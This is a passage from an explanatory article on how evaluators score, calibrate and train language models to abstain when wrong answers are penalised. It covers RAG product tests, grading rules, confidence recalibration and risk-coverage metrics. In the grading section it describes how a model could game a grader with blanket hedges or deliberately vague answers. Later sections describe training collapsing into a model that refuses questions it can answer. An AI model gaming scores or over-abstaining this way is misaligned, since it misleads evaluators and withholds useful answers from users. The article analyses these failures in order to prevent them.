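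Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.1 this is about 22 out of 32, or 69%. The rate makes sense only alongside the model's accuracy. If Fable 5.1 turned one of its abstentions into a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise to 22 out of 31, or 71%, although it had made no new errors. A model that almost never answers has a rate close to zero. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

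### A hidden penalty for retrieval systems

Many companies use language models through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches documents and passes what it finds to the model. A customer usually wants such a system to answer from the documents or report that it can't. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products with *L* = 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. They did not mention the penalty in the prompts, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as shipped.

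The test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and one web document for each question. Eighteen of the documents did not contain the answer. The test kept the questions for those documents as "knowledge-gap canaries", which a system limited to its documents should decline. Each product was given the full set three times and lost 4 points whenever it answered a canary, even if the answer was true.

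Scores in the table below are in points per 100 questions. The figures in brackets are recalculated from the published results, with true answers to canaries counted as right.

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Canaries answered | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 92.5 (92.9) | 91.6 (93.8) | 84.0 (84.4) |
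| Score at *L* = 4 | 86.2 (87.2) | 79.3 (84.8) | 76.7 (77.7) |
| Score at *L* = 9 | 75.7 (77.7) | 58.8 (69.8) | 64.5 (66.5) |

Gemini's product had the highest accuracy, but it answered 53 of the 54 canary trials. The three products differed in how often they declined, but they were almost equally reliable when they did answer, with between 97% and 98% of their answers right. The same OpenAI model without documents scored −193 points per 100 questions, far below the always-abstain baseline.

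According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product came first at every penalty they tried, and CustomGPT.ai's overtook Gemini's at the highest one. Both results depend on the canary rule. If true answers count as right regardless of their source, Gemini's product leads at *L* = 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at *L* = 9. Eighteen questions out of 1,000 are enough to change the ranking.

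The rule is defensible for a customer who wants only answers that the documents support. A law firm might prefer no answer to one from the model's memory, which is unlikely to contain the right answer when the documents are private. Do Rosario and colleagues suspect that products which never decline would invent answers in that setting, but they did not test this. But an unsupported true answer is a different fault from a false one, so reporting the canary results separately is clearer than including them in the score with the same penalty.

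CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer about 334 times over the three runs, but only 45 of those questions were canaries. The collection contained the answers to the other 289, and for 258 of those the product's search had returned no sources. Most of the abstentions therefore resulted from failed searches, and a better search engine would have turned many of them into right answers.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this, released their logs, and did not rank their own product first. They found afterwards that the test had not measured the products purely as shipped. The OpenAI and Gemini products had each received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's had not, because it doesn't accept such instructions with each request. On the canaries, Gemini's product differed from the other two by too much for chance to explain.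 OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's differed by only one question out of 18, which chance could easily explain.

### Replies that are hard to grade

**Hedged answers.** AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The right answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply admits to not knowing but adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the instructions class it as not attempted. SimpleQA's instructions count hedged replies as answers. A reply is correct if it includes the right answer and nothing false, and wrong if it includes a false statement, even a hedged one.

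Either approach can work. Under the first, a hedged answer earns nothing, though a user might still act on the wrong name. Under the second, it earns the full point if it is right and takes the full penalty if it is wrong. The approach to avoid is a mixture, in which a hedged answer earns a point if it is right and counts as an abstention if it is wrong. A model could then begin every reply with "I'm not certain, but" and never lose a point. Its expected score would be *p*, as under accuracy scoring, and the penalty would have no effect. An evaluator can create this loophole by accident, for instance if the grader checks for the right answer first and for signs of doubt second.

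A reply can be an abstention without including the words "I don't know". It may instead describe the topic in general terms or recommend an official website. Do Rosario and colleagues used a small language model to separate abstentions from attempts before grading. During trial runs, they discovered that this model was failing without any warning and that the backup method would have marked every abstention as wrong. At *L* = 4, this would have lowered the score of CustomGPT.ai's product by more than half, or about 44 points per 100 questions.

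Asking the model to use a fixed phrase for abstentions makes them easier to detect, but the choice of phrase may affect how often a model abstains. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten different wordings of the "I don't know" option in a related multiple-choice test, which makes it harder for a model to score well by having learned one phrase.

**Empty replies and technical failures.** AA-Omniscience counts an empty reply as an abstention. Do Rosario and colleagues excluded technical failures and consistently empty replies from the score, and disclosed each exclusion. Ravikumar argues that an abstention should be an action the model selects, not a missing prediction. This supports keeping failures separate, since a crash doesn't show whether the model can abstain when it should. But excluding failures would favor a product that crashes on hard questions, so the number of failures should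 appear next to the score.

**Safety refusals.** Evaluators score safety refusals differently. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests that trigger its safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, and Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included these answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. A test of abstention needs a separate category for refusals. It also needs to label replies from a substitute model, because they reflect a different system's judgment.

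**Requests for clarification.** AA-Omniscience treats a request for more context as not attempted. That is reasonable when the question is clear, as the benchmark's questions are meant to be. Its question-writing system, for example, rejected "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" in favor of one that specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. If a question is ambiguous, asking what the user meant may be the best reply, and a score of zero undervalues it. The evaluator can remove such questions, or supply the missing detail and grade the reply that follows.

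**Wrong reference answers.** The proportion of faulty questions can vary widely within one benchmark. The audit of MMLU that Ravikumar cites found errors in 57% of the virology questions, compared with an average of about 6.5%. If wrong answers carry a high penalty, a model that declined every virology question could outscore one that knew the subject well, and so appear to have better judgment. When several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, a person should check the reference answer.

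Numerical answers are especially hard to grade because someone has to decide how close is close enough. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions are inconsistent about this. They accept 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but class 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. They require a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, yet accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong when the reference is "1.5.0". A model could therefore gain a point, gain nothing or lose a point for the same kind of reply.

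**Deliberate vagueness.** If a grader treats vague replies leniently, a model can use them to avoid the penalty for errors. Asked for the year of a treaty signed in 1907, it might reply "in the early twentieth century". That reply isn't false, as "1905" would be, and a generous grader might mark it correct. The danger is greatest when developers train a model on the same scores, because training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty most easily. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with plain abstentions. Small models were trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Early in training, many batches of sample replies to a question contained only errors and abstentions, so the training pushed the models towards abstaining. In one setting, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

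Gao and colleagues studied abstention, not vagueness, but a model has more incentive to give a vague reply that sometimes earns a point than to abstain and never earn one. The simplest defence is to state in the question how precise the answer must be and give no credit for anything less precise. An evaluator should also read a sample of the replies that were not penalised, especially if the model was trained with a similar grader.

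### Using language models as graders

Large tests need an automatic grader, which is usually another language model. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades matched theirs most closely. Do Rosario and colleagues used a panel of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and took the majority verdict. The grading was blind to which product had produced each reply. The panel was unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings.

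Judges that usually agree can still be biased in the cases where they don't. When one judge reached its daily usage limit, a designated primary judge had to settle ties between the other two. The missing votes later reversed all 12 verdicts settled this way, and 10 of the reversals favoured CustomGPT.ai's product. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, particularly when the reference answer is faulty, because they all receive the same one.

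Even a low rate of grading errors can matter at these penalties. If a grader marks 10 right answers out of 1,000 as wrong at *L* = 4, the model loses 5 points per 100 questions. The gap between the Gemini and CustomGPT.ai products at that penalty was 2.6 points.

### A grading checklist

- Write the grading rules before collecting any replies, and include examples of hedged, vague and partial answers.
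- Specify the required precision in each question.
- Treat a hedged answer the same way whether it turns out to be right or wrong.
- Record safety refusals, substitute models and technical failures separately from abstentions.
- Run a few replies with known grades through the whole system, including several abstentions in unusual wording.
- Have a person check a random sample from each category, plus every question on which strong models agree with each other but not with the reference answer.
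- Publish the exact prompt, so that readers can see how much the model knew about the scoring.

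## Deciding which answers to release

After a model drafts an answer to every question on a test, a selection function determines which drafts the user sees. Usually, the system releases a draft if its confidence score reaches a cutoff, and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the score equals the true probability that the answer is right, the best cutoff is the answer threshold, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Most uncorrected scores don't equal that probability.

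### Computing a confidence score

The score that takes the least compute comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token as it writes, because it needs no extra generation. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71, so a system with a cutoff of 0.5 would withhold the answer if it used the product and release it if it used the mean. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The scores also depend on wording, since a model may be certain that the capital is Paris and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "The city of Paris". *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that encourage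 abstention, warns that answer length and the method of combining tokens can both distort such scores.

P(True) is a score that comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Terven and colleagues show the model the question and the proposed answer, and tell it to reply only "True" or "False". They then read the probabilities of those two words and calculate

P(True) = probability of "True" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False").

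If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The model has to process the question and the answer again, but it doesn't have to generate any text.

Stated confidence is simpler still, since the prompt asks for a number alongside the answer. This works with any chatbot and uses only a few extra tokens, but the numbers can be uninformative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini to rate its confidence on 50 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. It obtained a usable number for only three of them, and the ratings were nearly constant, averaging 0.92, although the model got almost everything wrong.

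Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* draws ten extra responses per question and groups two answers together only if each implies the other, so "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" would count as one. This takes about eleven times as much generation as a single answer, plus the comparisons. A score based on ten samples is also too coarse to separate an answer that is 95% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely. Like the two-answer check in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Agreement can still be worth the extra compute on ambiguous questions, where Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, found repetition among samples more reliable than either token probabilities or the model's checks of its own answers.

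An evaluator who can read a model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from them whether an answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run but needs labelled examples.

None of these scores is best everywhere. On 50 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement had the strongest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). Stated confidence gave the best trade-off between errors and coverage on the same questions, but with only 50 of them, all the differences could be noise. For longer texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that stated confidence beat both P(True) and token probabilities. It is therefore sensible to compare two or three scores on a sample of the questions the system will face.

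### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90%

Suppose *L* = 3, so that *t* = 0.75, and a system releases 100 answers because each has a score of 0.9. If only 70 are right, it gains 70 points and loses 90.

The score may still rank answers well. The mistake is to treat it as a probability and compare it directly with *t*.

In an October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, 2,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and used P(True) to decide which answers to release at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Using the raw scores, they released answers to 71.0% of the questions on average, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. They then recalibrated the scores on 500 other questions, which did not change the order of the answers. Coverage fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%. On their scale, where a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, the result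 improved from −7.5 points per 100 questions to +2.4.

### Recalibrating on labelled answers

To recalibrate a score, an evaluator collects answers to questions with known solutions, records each answer's score and whether it was right, and fits a rule that converts scores into probabilities. The questions must be separate from the test.

Isotonic regression fits such a rule by assuming only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score, and wherever the share of right answers falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint average. The resulting estimate rises in steps and never falls as the score increases.

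The table shows an invented example with 500 labelled answers, 100 at each score.

| Raw score | Right out of 100 | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 54 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 86 | 0.86 |

The answers that scored 0.80 were right less often than those that scored 0.70, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns both a probability of 57%. At *L* = 3, a filter based on the raw scores would release the bottom three rows, with 210 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and score 210 − 270 = −60. A filter based on the recalibrated probabilities would release only the last row and score 86 − 42 = +44. The recalibrated filter would do about as well on new questions of the same kind.

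Platt scaling, the main alternative to isotonic regression, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It is less flexible but also less likely to overfit a small sample. In tests on mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most, and that 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement.

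Fifty examples are not enough for a high threshold, though. If the 20 highest-scoring answers in the sample are all right, isotonic regression assigns them a probability of 100%, and the filter will release similar answers however large the penalty. But even if such answers are right only 86% of the time, all 20 would be right in about one sample in 20. At *L* = 9, releasing them would lose 0.4 points per answer on average.

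Recalibration also cannot make a poor score informative. If 60% of a model's answers are right, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a filter using that score can only release all the answers or none.

### When the questions change

A recalibrated score may be wrong for questions unlike those used to recalibrate it. Suppose answers that scored 0.9 were right 70% of the time on the general trivia used for recalibration, but are right only 45% of the time on case law questions. The filter still assigns them 70%, so at *L* = 1 it releases them and loses an average of 0.1 points per answer.

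If the new test contains more questions on difficult topics, but answers with a given score on a given topic are right as often as before, the evaluator can give those topics more weight in the old data and refit the rule. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this works only if the old data cover the new kinds of question. Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the relationship between score and accuracy within a topic.

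*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) measured the damage from fitting isotonic rules on one set of questions and applying them to another, for example from easy to harder mathematics problems, or from history and general knowledge to science. For comparison, it also fitted a rule on labelled questions from the new set. A method that added unlabelled questions from the new set closed between 17% and 102% of the gap to that rule, with a median of 87%. But in one transfer, one version of the method did worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* also found that rules might transfer from dataset A to dataset B but not from B to A.

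Some confidence scores stay more accurate than others when the source of questions changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems in an unfamiliar language, token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a method that learns from agreement between samples. Even so, the safest remedy is a small set of labelled answers from the new source.

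### A learned selector on TriviaQA

Recalibration does not change how answers are ranked, so any further improvement has to come from a better score. Terven and colleagues therefore trained a separately adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, the selector, to predict whether an answer is right. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 training questions, and the selector learned from the resulting 8,000 labelled examples. The filter and the selector then scored the same answers to the test questions, both using Platt-style logistic recalibration.

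They also tried policy learning, which uses reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to abstain. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The table includes the most successful of the four variants. Coverage and scores are averages over the 65% and 85% thresholds, while selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers at both. The results for each trained system combine three training runs.

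| | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA points per 100 | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Raw P(True) filter | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.52 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.94 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
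| Best policy-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors. Its advantage was 1.83 points per 100 questions, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.59. A simple logistic rule fitted to the old P(True) scores with the same 8,000 examples did no better than the filter, so the extra labels alone don't explain the advantage.

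The results behind the averages differ widely by threshold. At 65%, the filter and the selector both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector had a lower error rate (16.2% instead of 23.0%). Almost all of the extra coverage came at 85%, where the filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 20.9%. P(True) hardly ever identified an answer as more than 85% likely to be right, so the filter was correct to withhold nearly everything at that threshold, but this made it of little use.

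The evidence on policy learning is weaker. Terven and colleagues compared ways of calculating the reward and of exposing the model to different thresholds, but the training runs varied too much for any comparison to be conclusive. The comparison with the selector was also uneven. Each policy-learning run used 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector, although the twelve policy-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total and the three selector runs took only 1.9. The results favour the selector on this training budget, but a better training recipe might change that.

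The methods were tested for transfer on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, without any new calibration data. All of them scored worse than answering nothing. The selector was right on 57% of the answers it released, but even the lower threshold required 65%. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall, since the automatic grader accepted only listed answers. A partial human review corrected some of the grader's mistakes and raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40. That is close enough to zero that the selector might not be harmful on these questions, but there is no evidence that it helps.

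### Training with an error penalty

A filter does not change the answering model, so only the cutoff has to change when the penalty does. Training the model to abstain avoids the extra scoring step and might also teach the model to answer better.

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li used the error-penalty scale as the training reward. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of *L* = 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

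The results on competition mathematics were less dramatic. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34.4%. Of the answers it gave, 95.8% were right, compared with 88.6% before. If the test deducts 10 points per error, the model trained at *L* = 10 scores about 35 points per 100 questions and the one trained without a penalty scores about −25. If the test deducts nothing for errors, the model trained without a penalty scores about 26 points higher than the other. Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their models with one that states its confidence and leaves an outside rule to apply the threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the models trained with a penalty did better when errors were penalized.

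In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the most success when they trained a model to state its confidence and again applied the threshold outside the model. They derived the reward by averaging a penalized score over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the model states confidence *c*, a right answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one loses *c*². An answer with a 70% chance of being right then earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, but 0.45 if it states either 0.5 or 0.9. In general, the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the reward a strictly proper scoring rule.

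They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The trained model's average calibration error was 0.177, compared with 0.560 for the same model trained only to answer correctly, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). GPT-5 was much more accurate, at 68.0%, but its calibration error was about the same, at 0.160.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training and concluded that calibration transfers to new subjects. It transferred only in part. The calibration error fell from 0.821 in the original model to 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but that is still far too large for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model was right on only 5.8% of the questions, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 54% of the time. It therefore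 released at least 40 wrong answers and at most six right ones per 100 questions, which at *L* = 1 would have lost it at least 34 points.

The wider literature is also divided on whether abstention training transfers. Wen and colleagues cite one study that found it useful across tasks and another that found it generalized poorly across subjects and models.

### One model for many penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and deploying them all is awkward. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single mathematics model by drawing *L* at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than this model.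 Wu and colleagues had tried something similar, with thresholds drawn from across the range 0 to 1, and found that the stated threshold made almost no difference.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced Wu and colleagues' failure to the way GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, scales rewards. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards at *L* = 1 are −1 and 0, which differ from their average by 0.5. At *L* = 9, they are −9 and 0, which differ from their average by 4.5. After the division, a wrong answer gets −1 and an abstention gets +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has an effect only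 in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

Their remedy was to omit the division. Large penalties then threatened to dominate the training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, in a way that left the best decision unchanged. (This may not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, since they used a version of GRPO without the division at least for their logic puzzles.)

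With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model became more cautious as the threshold in its prompt rose. Between thresholds of 10% and 90%, its average abstention rate over eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore adjust its caution to many penalties, but its accuracy at the 90% threshold was well short of the level requested. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell below the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, and the model scored lower than a system that always abstains.

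He and colleagues also compared this approach with a model trained to state its confidence, with a cutoff applied outside the model. The stated-confidence model scored higher at the smaller of two sizes (23.5 points per 100 questions against 21.4) and lower at the larger (23.6 against 26.1). It only stated its confidence in steps of 0.1, so moving the cutoff from 0.81 to 0.89 had no effect. The model that read the threshold from its prompt could respond to changes of 0.01. Neither approach has a clear overall advantage yet.

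### Collapse into always abstaining

Training with an error penalty sometimes produces a model that answers nothing. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this on the logic puzzles at *L* = 20. At *L* = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later. Gao and colleagues saw a model stop answering entirely in one setting. In another, at *L* = 1, the effect was milder, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up declining 83% of questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and answering only 11.9% correctly.

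*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can stop answering even questions it gets right. Suppose *L* = 9, and a model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the training questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. On average, answering earns 0.5 points on an easy question but loses 7 on a hard one. If training mainly shifts a general tendency to answer, the heavy losses on hard questions make the model answer fewer easy ones too. Once the model almost always abstains, its sampled replies contain hardly any answers for the algorithm to reward. Standard training also pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal.

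They tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. Meanwhile, the average reward rose towards zero because declining to answer avoids losses, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

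In this analysis, a model can collapse only if answering every question loses points on average, which happens when its overall accuracy is below *t*. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derived a similar rule differently in *Honesty Is a Race*. They gave a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a right answer, and predicted that a model would keep answering if its initial accuracy exceeded the ratio of the first reward to the second. No run that started above that ratio collapsed, either on grade-school mathematics or in six other settings where a model could choose between a guaranteed reward and a riskier one. Their mathematics model started at 70% accuracy, which puts the boundary at an *L* of about 2.3.

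Some runs just beyond the line survived because the model's accuracy improved fast enough during training. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward for right answers and reducing it later. In one of their logic tasks, the model chose the riskier, correct verdict at least 67% of the time when trained this way, compared with at most 47% when training used the final reward throughout.

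Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, rewards abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers to a question is right. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave right answers to 34.9% of questions when trained with the fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1, and to 42.7% when trained with KARL. KARL also raised wrong answers from 11.5% to 16.7%, so it scores better only when the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is below 1.5. At *L* = 3, the model trained with the fixed reward would score about zero and the one trained with KARL about −7.

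Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. It answers every question and reports its confidence, and an outside rule applies *t* afterwards. The reward must include a large enough bonus for correct answers. If it depended on calibration alone, a model with a 30% chance of success could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. When the reward covered both correctness and calibration, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In these experiments a probe read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they don't show that stated confidence would work as well. The training questions were also chosen so that answering everything would lose points, and all the models came from one family.

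## Summarising results across thresholds and unequal errors

Suppose that two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 70 right. Model B answers 60 questions and gets 55 right. With an error penalty of *L*, their average scores per question are:

- Model A: 0.70 − 0.30*L*
- Model B: 0.55 − 0.05*L*

Model A scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but each one-point increase in the penalty lowers its score by 0.25 points more than it lowers Model B's. B overtakes A at *L* = 0.6, which corresponds to an answer threshold of 37.5%.

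The scores don't show why B does better at higher penalties. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that a difference in score need not reflect better abstention decisions, and compares error rates at matched coverage instead. Here, the evaluator would withhold A's 40 least confident answers and compare the error rate on the remaining 60 with B's. If three were wrong, A would beat B at every penalty, and A's only fault would be its cutoff, which the user can change. If A's confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, about 18 would be wrong, and B would be better. The same comparison works for a model trained to abstain, which has a single level of coverage, because the evaluator can move the other system's cutoff to match it.

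### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

To see how a system performs at every level of coverage, an evaluator ranks its answers by confidence and releases them one at a time. The table shows this for an invented system that answers six questions and gets four right.

| Answers released | Confidence of the latest answer | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors released, as a share of all questions |
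|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | Right | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.80 | Wrong | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.70 | Right | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.55 | Right | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 33% | 33% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener's work on selective classification. In this example, the risk jumps when the system releases its third answer, then falls because the next two are right.

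The best place to stop depends on the penalty. At *L* = 1, the system scores highest by releasing five answers, which earn 4 − 1 = 3 points. At *L* = 3, those five would earn only 1 point, so the system should stop after two answers, which earn 2 points. Each user needs only one part of the curve, so some researchers report the risk at a few levels of coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention on scientific questions, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

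The left-hand end of the curve is unreliable because it depends on very few answers. At a threshold of 85%, the calibrated filter tested by Terven and colleagues released two answers on TriviaQA, both right, and one on NQ-Open, which was wrong. Its selective risk was therefore 0% on TriviaQA and 100% on NQ-Open. Even a system that is wrong 75% of the time would get two out of two right about once in 16 attempts. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recommends against interpreting the risk when a system has released fewer than 50 answers. Fifty is still a small number for users who need a very low error rate, since 50 right answers out of 50 are consistent with an error rate of 5%.

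### What the area measures hide

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the six answers above it is (0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.333)/6 = 0.186. Ranking the same answers at random would give 0.333 on average, which is the overall error rate. The accuracy-rejection area is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system discards its least confident ones. It equals 1 − AURC, which here is 0.814.

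AURC depends heavily on the top of the ranking, because one early error makes up a large share of the few answers released so far. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the errors by the number of all questions instead, as in the last column of the table, and calls the area under the new curve AUGRC (G for "generalized"). An error in first place then adds only twice as much as one in the middle. The AUGRC of the six answers is 0.111.

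Choosing between AURC and AUGRC can change which method scores best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and the top three differed between the two measures on five of them. On one image dataset, AURC scored a method better even though it was less accurate and ranked its answers less well by confidence, because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may magnify mistakes in the answer key. But real errors among the most confident answers should count heavily for a user who accepts only those answers.

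If a system's cutoff varies evenly from releasing no answers to releasing all of them, its average score per question is 0.5 − (1 + *L*) × AUGRC, where *L* is the error penalty. The system with the lower AUGRC therefore has the higher average score at any penalty. But users don't pick cutoffs at random, and AUGRC can be a misleading guide to performance at the cutoffs they use. Suppose two systems each answer six questions and get two wrong. System X is wrong on its first and sixth most confident answers, and system Y on its third and fourth.

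| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.436 | 0.261 |
| AUGRC | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Points at *L* = 1, with the best cutoff | 3 | 2 |
| Points at *L* = 3, with the best cutoff | 1 | 2 |

The two systems have equal AUGRC and Y has a much better AURC, but a user with *L* = 1 should choose X. Traub and colleagues recommend area measures for developing and comparing methods, and selective risk at a fixed cutoff for a particular application. They also suggest restricting the area to part of the curve when the rest is irrelevant.

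An area measures how well confidence scores rank the answers, but not whether the model declines at the right time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest accuracy-rejection area, at 0.533. Yet at penalties of 10 and above, its own decisions about when to answer scored an average of −0.52 after adjusting for the size of the penalty, while declining every question would have scored zero.

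### UtilityBench: a separate penalty for each question

The measures so far treat every error in a test as equally harmful. UtilityBench, the benchmark by Lei and colleagues, gives each question its own penalty. Half of its 15,000 questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, for instance because they leave out essential information.

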